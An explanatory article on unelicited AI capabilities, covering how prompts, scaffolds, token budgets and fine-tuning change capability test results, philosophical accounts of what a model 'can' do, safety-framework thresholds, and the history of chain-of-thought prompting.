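# Unelicited AI capabilities and when a capability level counts as reached

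## Capability tests and the dates attached to their results

An unelicited capability is something an AI model would do reliably in the right set-up, but that nobody has yet got it to do. Users and researchers have repeatedly found such abilities in language models months after release by wording a request differently, adding tools, letting the model work for longer or training it a little more. Researchers call this work elicitation. Elicitation matters because companies and governments decide how to treat a model largely based on tests, and a test shows only what the testers managed to elicit. When someone later gets the same model to do more, people disagree about whether the new method revealed an ability or added one, and about when the model reached the level in question. The answer affects whether a statement such as "as of March, this model could not do X" is true.

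### The model and what surrounds it

A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights, and the largest models have billions or even trillions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers usually begin with pre-training, running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network for weeks or months. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a comparatively small amount of data, such as example answers to imitate or rewards for good outputs. Once training stops, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again, and anyone who copies them to another computer has the same model.

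A model's prompt, scaffold and token budget can all change while its weights stay the same. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any instructions. The scaffold is the program around the model. It passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, feeds back the results, stores notes and calls the model again, so that the model can act as an agent and work through a task in many steps. The token budget is the amount of text, counted in word pieces called tokens, that the model may read and write on one task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A claim that "ChatGPT can do this" may be about a model or the whole system.

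Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it changes the weights, sometimes only very slightly. It can look like another way of using a finished model or like making a new one.

### How testers measure a capability

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break a capability test into its parts. The testers choose a task, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and collect many instances of it. They use a prompt template to turn each instance into text for the model. They also need criteria for a good answer and a metric that turns their judgements into a number, such as the share of flaws found. Often they add a baseline for comparison, for example another system's score.

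The same framework separates a model's identity from its operating context. Identity includes the network's design and parameters, its version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Operating context includes the tools, the settings and the token limit. A score depends on both, and the operating context can change it a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the effect of the token limit on hacking tasks. It used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, here 80%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. More tokens do not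 help on every test, though. On HealthBench, a set of health tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

For this reason a capability is best defined as something a model would do reliably *under stated conditions*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly includes the phrase "in specific conditions". Neither wording specifies which conditions may count, a problem philosophers also face when they study human abilities.

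Published research often omits the conditions of a capability test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Some recent models can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Of the full-text papers on such models, 21.2% disclosed the setting. Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that a capability claim without its set-up is really a claim about one testing configuration. They did not rerun any tests, so the audit does not show how many of the published failures would turn into successes. It does show that most readers could not check this themselves, because they would not know what to rerun.

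### What a threshold is for

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a safety framework, a law or a threat model ties to a particular danger or duty. A company might decide that a model able to break into a well-defended network without human help needs much tighter protection than earlier models. It then picks a test and a passing score to represent that level of ability. It also commits in advance to steps it will take if a model reaches that level, such as guarding the weights against theft, restricting who may use the model or holding back its release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks.

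Some rules trigger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability, because harm itself arrives too late to be a useful trigger. Others use the amount of computation spent on training, which is easy to count but a poor measure of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) grants that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, but rates it a closer one than computation and reports that capability thresholds had become the most common type. These thresholds depend on the test, however. If testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the score stays below the threshold and the promised safeguards are not applied.

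### Why a model can surprise its makers

Ordinary software does more or less what its programmers wrote it to do, and they can check its specification, but no specification lists what a language model can do. During pre-training, the network processes text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Arithmetic, translation and programming all help with these predictions, so a model learns them without anyone specifying them in advance.

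Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text. OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the computing resources, according to Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). But the forecast covers an average, and Bowman points out that developers can't use it to predict which skills will appear. He compares investing in a new model to buying a mystery box. On the 202 tasks of BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language tests, larger models did better overall, but performance on a single task might rise smoothly, jump, stay flat or fall.

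It can also take time to discover what a trained model can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, but researchers seem to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training had ended. GPT-3 could also solve harder problems when users got it to write out its reasoning, but people discovered this only several months after the model became widely available to the public.

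Bowman concludes from this history that no known procedure can rule out users finding an important behaviour that the developers were unaware of. Two other claims in the paper explain why. First, a failed request is weak evidence of inability, because a model that fails will often succeed consistently once someone rewords the request. Testers therefore cannot rule out an ability just because their prompts fail. Second, nobody knows a satisfactory way to read a model's knowledge and skills from its weights, so testers cannot check for the ability by inspecting the model directly.

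The argument rests mainly on one model and does not estimate how often surprises occur or how large they are. Bowman also warns against the opposite mistake of crediting a model with a general ability after one success, which may come from a memorised example. Still, the central claim has held up. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, and that techniques for explaining a model's outputs from its inner workings remain unreliable.

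In the week that OpenAI announced GPT-4, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model had a "capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it (Clark, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that the public would find out over the coming years by using it. Clark pointed to the jump in performance, the new ability to take in images and the much longer inputs, which opened up more uses than anyone could have tried before the launch. He concluded that nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either. His claim of an overhang was a prediction, and he did not measure how large the overhang was.

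### An invented timeline

Suppose a company trains a model, and an outside institute has a threshold test of 20 hacking tasks. A model reaches the level of concern if it solves at least 10 of them.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| November | The company finishes the weights. |
| January | The company releases the model. |
| March | The institute runs the test with a simple scaffold. The model solves 4 tasks and fails. |
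| October | Another team repeats the test with the same weights and a new scaffold. The model solves 13 tasks and passes. |
| December | After a review, the company and the institute accept that the model has crossed the level. |

The new scaffold lets the model keep notes and check its own work. It contains no hints about the 20 tasks, and the token budget has not changed. "The same weights" is a stronger condition than "the same product", because developers often fine-tune a system after release, and a product can keep its name while its model changes. If the weights had changed over the summer, the October result might not be evidence of what the March model could do.

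Four dates in this story could count as the date the model "reached" the level. The weights were complete in November, and the model has had whatever capabilities they support since then. Any danger from use inside the company could start at that point, well before the public saw the model, and the leading developers do have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders got access in January, when the model was released. If anyone can download the weights, the release also cannot be undone, because the company has no way to recall the copies when it gets bad news in October.

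A recorded test first showed the ability in October. That date depends as much on the testers as on the model. If the second team had written its scaffold in April, it would have demonstrated the ability then, with the same model weights. A user might even have done the same thing privately in June. People had accepted the result by December, after a review, but acceptance could have taken much longer if the company had disputed the scoring or another laboratory had failed to repeat the test.

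The March date shows only when the model failed, and the failure could have had various causes. The evaluation organisation METR advises testers to sort failures by how readily better elicitation would fix them. METR (2024) calls a bottleneck "spurious" if testers can easily fix it and it reflects no real limit of the model, such as a scaffold that garbles the model's commands. A "real" bottleneck has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. METR also allows for fixes that help on one kind of task and cause trouble on another. The institute's March report would have been far more useful if the institute had noted which of these cases it had seen. After October, it is still true that the model solved 4 of 20 tasks with this scaffold, but the claim that the model cannot do these tasks is much harder to defend.

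### Better models and neglected features

An ability is latent if the model's existing weights support it but no test has yet shown it. On the simplest reading of the invented case, the model had a latent ability in March, and the October team demonstrated it. People often confuse latent ability with two other things.

Ordinary progress can be mistaken for the discovery of a latent ability. Suppose the company had released a successor with new weights in October, and it had passed. The headline might be the same ("AI can now break into networks"), but it would describe a different model. Bowman notes that a model can fail a task consistently while a new one, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does it well. The older model need not have had a latent ability. Academic papers make this confusion easy because many test models that were already behind. Gringras and Salahshoor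 scored models on an index that merges many benchmarks and found that the median paper used one 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time of testing. Among the 746 papers with an index score that gave their test date, rather than leaving it to be estimated, the gap was 3.52 points. Both figures compare different models. To find a latent ability, a tester has to keep the weights fixed and change something else.

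The other is an ability that everyone in the field knows about but few people use. Clark's phrase is now used for this as well. OpenAI's policy paper *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) applies the term to the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. According to the usage records it cites, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user on the same paid plan, and 19% of active users on OpenAI's plan for large businesses had never tried its data analysis tool. OpenAI built and advertises that tool, so the ability is already known. Training courses and habit might close a gap of this kind, but they would not have helped the institute in March, which did not know the ability existed.

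## What it means to say that a model can do something

In the invented timeline, the model solved 4 of 20 hacking tasks in March, and in October another team got the same weights to solve 13. Whether the model "could" pass in March depends partly on what "could" means, so two people can accept every recorded result and still disagree. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it takes to be able to do something, and several of their distinctions apply to language models with little change.

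### Which facts "can" takes for granted

In "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis argued that to say someone can do a thing is to say that doing it is compatible with certain facts, and that speakers seldom spell out which ones. He said that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it and an ape's do not. But Lewis had never learned Finnish, so in a sense that takes this fact into account as well, he could not speak it.

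Disputes about AI models often arise because people hold different conditions fixed, and both sides can be right about the model. Someone who holds only the weights fixed will say that the March model could already solve 13 tasks, but someone who also holds the simple scaffold fixed will say that it could not.

Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. In an example from Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), "Jian can hit a home run" is a general claim, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" concerns one occasion. A gagged Finnish speaker has the general ability to speak Finnish but not the specific one. Lewis had the anatomy to learn Finnish but had neither ability.

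AI companies use filters to block harmful model outputs before users see them. If such a filter worked perfectly, the product could no longer produce hate speech, for example, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model inside it would keep the general ability to do so, which the filter only "masks". This would matter to anyone worried about theft, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter.

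### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, how the speaker uses it in actual situations. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence and starts again still knows the grammar.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction, because the same test can hamper the two in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives examples. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A model that has only been pre-trained may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives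 the story's correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. Human participants also tend to get instructions and practice trials, while models often get only the question.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can credit a model with any ability by calling every failure a failure of performance. Applying it requires a rule for deciding which failures count against an ability, and Harding and Sharadin try to supply one.

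### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The idea goes back to early twentieth-century accounts of human ability, according to which a person can do something if she would do it once she chose to. Harding and Sharadin reach their version by repairing simpler ones, using the example of whether Kevin, an imaginary antiques expert, can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

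Kevin might guess right about one vase, so the tester needs to give him many and see a high rate of success. But he might also fail in a badly lit room and still have his expertise. This suggests a definition on which someone has an ability if there are *some* conditions in which he reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers work with this definition and that it is too generous, because Kevin could meet it by memorising these particular vases, or by sorting them by wear and tear in a collection where the shabby ones happen to be fakes.

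Models sometimes score well on a test by using shortcuts or by memorising the questions. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Its performance dropped when researchers built examples in which simple rules of thumb gave the wrong answer, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its score on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

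The full definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. "Trying" is shorthand for the "if" part and does not imply that the model has a will or a mind.

A tester can find out whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input and watching the output. Suppose the model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt had told the model to say 57 whatever the question, it would still say 57 after the change to 24. Its original answer would be correct, but it would not have been trying to add. The test does not require correct answers,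 so a model can also try and fail.

The changes need to be chosen carefully, because a model that multiplied instead of adding would pass both of these checks. Its answer would change when the numbers changed and stay the same when only the phrasing changed. To detect this, a tester could replace 23 + 34 with 22 + 35, which leaves the sum at 57 but lowers the product from 782 to 770. Harding and Sharadin accept that, in general, testers must look for changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers.

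In their procedure, the tester writes many questions, picks several sets of conditions and runs the model on the questions in each. The tester then discards every output that was not an attempt, using a test, fixed in advance, of whether the model was trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions in at least one set of conditions.

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt makes a model more likely to try the intended task. Having it write out a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It makes the model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but has little effect on its chance of success when it does, so a refusal is not evidence that the model can't do the task.

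Discarding outputs is also the weakest point of the procedure. If a tester discards 90 answers out of 100 as non-attempts and the other 10 are correct, the model has a perfect record on a very small sample. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims in such cases. It also helps to decide in advance what counts as trying, so that testers can't dismiss a failure as a non-attempt after seeing it.

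An old objection to conditional accounts of ability is that some people would succeed if they tried but cannot try. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the training removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin can borrow a repair from the literature on human action by requiring that some action be *practically available* to the model that, if tried, would typically lead to its doing X. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. The repair makes ability partly a matter of degree, which seems right for a system that works with probabilities.

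Behaviour alone does not always show what a model's output is aimed at, so researchers sometimes have to examine the model's internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they edited that internal position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is much better evidence that the network was tracking the board than a long list of legal moves. Such evidence is scarce for large models and almost nonexistent for models working as agents.

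### Where the model ends

These definitions also need to specify what "the model" includes. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Other software cuts the user's text into tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. A "temperature" setting controls how random the pick is.

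Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, which its weights and design completely determine. They treat everything else, including the prompt, the sampling method and the scaffold, as a background condition, because testers vary all these things and still call the model by the same name. Carro and colleagues took their distinction between a model's identity and its operating context from Harding and Sharadin.

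Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely a convention. Their rule is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. They also allow that a scaffold that chains many model calls in complex ways may amount to a new model. This is a large concession, because many disputes about elicitation concern such scaffolds, and they do not say how complex a scaffold must be to make a new model. The March verdict stands if the October team's scaffold made a new model, but not if the scaffold is a background condition, because then the weights had supported the capability since November.

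Other researchers prefer to ask what the larger system can do. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well once a scaffold added explicit reasoning and verification steps. They compare an agent's stored files to a notebook that a person consults so regularly that some philosophers count it as part of the person's thinking. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object to fixing the scale of analysis in advance, because tests of single drones reveal little about what a swarm can do.

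A capability claim should be about the core function when the concern is stolen or downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can build any scaffold around them. For a product that people can reach only through a company's website, the system they use matters more.

### One success in a million samples

A model can do something only if it succeeds reliably, so one working answer in a million attempts is not enough. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It might produce any text, including a correct proof, but they think there is very little it can do.

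A language model that succeeds once in a million tries is still very different from the random program. If the only correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the random program produces it about once in 10^94 tries. The model's weights therefore contain a lot of information about the answer, though not enough to produce it reliably.

For some tasks, such as breaking into a test computer, a program can automatically check each attempt and pick out any that succeed. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a million samples give a 63% chance and five million give more than 99%. It is more accurate to say that the model *with a checker and five million samples* can do the task than to say that the model alone can. One could argue that the model itself has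 the ability because the sampling method is a background condition. But a program that produces random output would also eventually succeed with a checker and enough samples, so reliable success of the whole arrangement is not enough to show that the model has the ability. Whether anyone could afford that many samples is a separate question that can be answered.

How reliably a model must do something before it counts as able to do it also depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin observe that, for some harmful outputs, people may be concerned if the model produces them in even one situation. A success rate too low to be useful to a customer may still be alarming when millions of people use the model every day.

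### Success after a million training examples

When a model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning on a million examples, Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model and attribute the success to it rather than to the original. They see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. On their account, the original model is like Lewis before his first Finnish lesson, able to learn the skill but not yet in possession of it.

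They soften this for small amounts of training. If a tiny fraction of the original training computation brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the untuned model already had it, and the amount needed could serve as a rough measure of how hard the ability was to elicit. Needing a million examples would usually suggest that the training taught the ability, though the count alone does not settle the matter. If all the examples drilled an answer format and none bore on the task, the model may well have had the ability before. Measures that separate revealing an ability from teaching it therefore have to consider the content of the training data as well as its amount.

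### Success when a person supplies the key step

A mathematician asks a model for a proof, and the model fails. She then suggests the crucial intermediate result, and the model completes the proof. On a literal reading of the conditional analysis, the model might get credit for the whole proof. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function that turns a test question into an input, which allows a function that adds the key step to every question.

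The condition about trying deals with the simple case where the prompt contains the answer and the model repeats it. The mathematician's case is harder because finishing the proof is real work. A tester could give the model a plausible but false step. If the model builds on that step without flagging the error, it was following her plan rather than looking for its own proof. The result then supports the narrower claim that the model can complete such proofs when someone gives it the key step.

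A workable rule is that help is fair if the tester could have written it before seeing the question. Telling a model to check its work meets this rule, but telling it which intermediate result to use does not, because the tester would need to have more or less solved the problem first. The October scaffold in the invented timeline was fair by this rule, since it contained no hints about the 20 tasks.

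Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware by using it. The relevant question for a threat assessment may be what people can do with the model, and testing the model alone is not enough to answer it.

### Right on one question, wrong on its neighbour

The last and most common hard case is a model that does a task well on some inputs and badly on others. Van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% of the time when it was unlikely, although the cipher was no harder. Newer models that reason at length do much better on the ciphers, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their performance. In another study, a model trained on taxi rides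 in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of unevenness in 18 recent models. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

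The researchers scored the same models in several ways. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. All five reached 100% on a lenient score, which credits success within four attempts. They averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a strict score, which requires consistent success across repeated tries and close variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

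Part of such a drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61%. A strict score below the single-try score therefore does not by itself show that a model can answer some variants but not others. The selection of questions also matters. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if people would find a failure absurd. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and a model's everyday error rate on easy questions is probably lower.

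Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such questions because they lack the capability or because they use it inconsistently. The perfect lenient scores of the top five models suggest inconsistency but don't prove it. The conditional analysis requires one set of conditions that works across the questions, while a lenient score in effect lets the tester pick the lucky attempt for each family afterwards. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. This looks more like a real weakness in visual perception than inconsistency.

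Whether 97% accuracy is enough to say that a model "can" count mugs depends on the purpose. It is enough for a person who will glance at the picture anyway. But an unattended process that makes a hundred such judgements, each with an independent 3% chance of error, would finish without a mistake only about one time in twenty.

### Two theories, one set of scores

A single set of answers can support several verdicts about what a model can do. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this is true of every test score. They argue that treating a score as evidence of ability assumes a theory of how ability produces answers, and they want evaluators to state that theory.

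Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, the oldest theory of how test scores relate to ability. It treats an observed score as true ability plus random error that averages out to zero, so the evaluator reports only the share of correct answers. Item response theory, which many modern school and university admissions tests use, also accounts for differences between questions. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how strongly success on the question depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

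If a = 1 and a model gets 80% of the answers right, the formula gives an ability 1.39 above the difficulty of the questions, because σ(1.39) is about 0.8. The model's estimated ability is therefore 1.39 if the questions have difficulty 0, and 3.39 if they have difficulty 2. In classical test theory, its score would be 80% in both cases.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and found that estimates of a model's ability depend on how its scores are interpreted. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Item response theory gave a lower estimate of its ability to spot sarcasm because the category questions were harder. Jo and Wilson also compared two theories that divide ability into separate skills. Under the first, poor film recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. The second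 included world knowledge as a skill, so poor recommendations could also mean that the model did not know much about the world. The models' estimated social reasoning was markedly higher under the second theory, even though their answers were the same.

All of these theories come from testing people, and Jo and Wilson think their shared assumption that errors are roughly random, and so cancel out over a long test, fails for AI. The wording of the prompt, the model's settings and the context push a model's score in a consistent direction. In their notation, the score on a question is θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε, where s, r and g are the shifts due to phrasing, settings and context, and only ε is random. Running the same prompt a thousand times shrinks the effect of ε but doesn't change the other three shifts, so the tester gets a very precise estimate of how the model does in that set-up.

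When Jo and Wilson compared the original questions with 20 reworded versions of each, accuracy on a task rose or fell by up to 15 percentage points. On one task, a small Gemma model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it once they averaged over the rewordings. The models in this experiment had at most 7 billion parameters. For the larger GPT-4.1 and its mini version, the differences on the film task were at most about 8 points.

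Jo and Wilson average over wording, defining ability as what remains when the effects of all natural phrasings cancel out. Harding and Sharadin would instead look for the conditions in which each model does best, and they recommend prompts tailored to the model. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a model scores 30% with one prompt, 40% with another and 95% with a third that doesn't reveal the answer. Its average is 55%, which might fall below a threshold. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, it can do the task, provided that 95% counts as reliable. The average is a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will get. For a dangerous ability, the best prompt is the better guide, because an attacker can try all three and keep the one that works.

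Some developers would say that a simple average is good enough for steering day-to-day work, as long as it goes up when models improve. Jo and Wilson do not want to ban such shortcuts, but they object that people later reuse the numbers for claims about safety or progress without revisiting the assumptions. They propose an "evaluation card" on which testers record what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. On a card for the institute's March test, testers would have had to list the simple scaffold among the things held fixed.

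## Abilities brought out by a change of prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of a capability test to change. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, so it is embarrassing when a published failure turns into a success because someone reworded the request. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

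Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting well before researchers published it, and the most impressive scores came from model weights that did not exist in 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. The usual story about the technique therefore holds only in a weaker form than the one in Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (2024). Matuschak says that researchers published the technique 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so people took a year and a half to find out that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought. Bowman drew on the same history when he argued that developers can't rule out behaviour they haven't seen.

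### What users found in 2020

The 2020 version of GPT-3 only continued text. Bowman notes that a model at that stage of training tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. Users therefore had to write the start of a text that would naturally continue with what they wanted. A common way to do this was few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with their answers, then a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. This worked well on many one-step tasks, but GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits.

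Early users of GPT-3 kept finding abilities that nobody had listed. Gwern Branwen's page *GPT 3* records that one user got it to write code for web pages from a plain description, and that another got it to match colour codes to emoji. In July 2020, according to Branwen's *Inner Monologue*, users of OpenAI's programming interface or AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found a way to improve the model's arithmetic. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when asked directly, but it could often solve them if the user wrote a scene in which a character works through the problem step by step.

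*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting off the first one. GPT-3 explained the first step wrongly but recovered after more prompting. The author then ran two separate conversations, one to pick out the first number and one to keep the running total, and asked again twice when GPT-3 gave no usable answer. The author admitted almost quitting several times. A reader who pasted in a similar opening question got a much poorer reply. Another commenter suspected that such demonstrations spread best when it is hard to see how much of the work the human is doing.

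That suspicion is fair, because a user who steers a model through a long conversation and rejects its bad answers supplies some of the skill, like the mathematician who suggests the key step of a proof. The reports also contain no success rates. But they show that people had the basic idea within a month or two of the GPT-3 paper. People still dispute whether the later academic work drew on these reports.

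### From anecdotes to scores

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of having Google's models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". They mostly fine-tuned the models to do this, but in some tests they changed only the prompt. In one of these, a model with 137 billion parameters had to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% right when the prompt included four examples with only the answers, and 20.1% when the examples also gave the value of each term (here −7, 7 and 5) before the total.

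Another test by Nye and colleagues shows that a scoring rule can hide a gain. The model had to predict the result of a short computer program, and it got 11% right when it answered directly. When a prompt made it trace the program line by line, it kept giving the final value under the wrong variable name, so the original rule would have scored it at roughly zero. The researchers changed the rule to accept the other name, and the score became 26.5%.

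In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models word problems for primary school children, preceded by eight solved examples that each included a few sentences of working. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

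The change of prompt raised a 137-billion-parameter Google model's score from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K, a harder set. Wei and colleagues also read the working behind 50 randomly chosen correct GSM8K answers. The reasoning was sound in 49 of them, so few of these answers were lucky guesses.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems when asked directly and 78.7% with the phrase. On GSM8K, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

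### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so a hard token gets no more layers than an easy one. If the model has to answer immediately, all the arithmetic must fit into that one pass. Nye and colleagues suggest that this is at least part of why models struggled with long calculations.

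Writing out the steps spreads the work over many passes. In the apple problem, the model first only has to work out that 23 − 20 is 3. It writes down the 3, then reads it in a later pass and adds 6, so the text serves as working memory. Nye and colleagues add that the model has to choose a definite number each time it writes one down, which should stop small errors inside the network from building up.

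Branwen uses a toy model to show that splitting a problem into easier steps can improve the final score a lot. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Branwen guesses that a model with a plain prompt might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much. Researchers now make this kind of comparison with a measure called compute-equivalent gain.

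Extra computation does not fully explain the improvement, though. Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it more computation but no intermediate results to read back. It scored 7.7% on MultiArith, about the same as with the ordinary prompt. To test whether the examples merely helped the model access relevant knowledge, they also put the reasoning after the answer, and the model scored 7.6%.

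GPT-3 did not write out the steps unprompted, even though doing so helps a lot. Branwen guesses that this is because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn to imitate. An answer usually follows a question directly in that text, so GPT-3 answered directly too.

### Which GPT-3 it was

The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% was measured on text-davinci-002, not on davinci, the original GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI offered several models under the name GPT-3, and the later ones had more training. The fine-tuning data for text-davinci-002 ran up to June 2021. Wei and colleagues also used text-davinci-002 for the GPT-3 results in the final version of their paper. Kojima and colleagues ran davinci as well, and the table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems that each version solved.

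| Version | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Examples with bare answers | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (2020) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

Adding the working to the examples in the prompt raised the original 2020 GPT-3 from about 49 of the 600 MultiArith problems to about 266. A test with ordinary few-shot prompts would therefore have badly underestimated the model. But it still failed more than half of these primary school problems, and the 93.0% score came from a model that OpenAI finished a year or more after the GPT-3 paper. If having a capability requires reliable success, the original GPT-3 could not do MultiArith with any prompt in the table.

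Wei and colleagues saw a similar difference between versions when they asked models for the last letters of the words in a name (for "Amy Brown", the answer is "yn"). With worked examples, davinci scored 28.4% and a later text-davinci version scored 55.8%.

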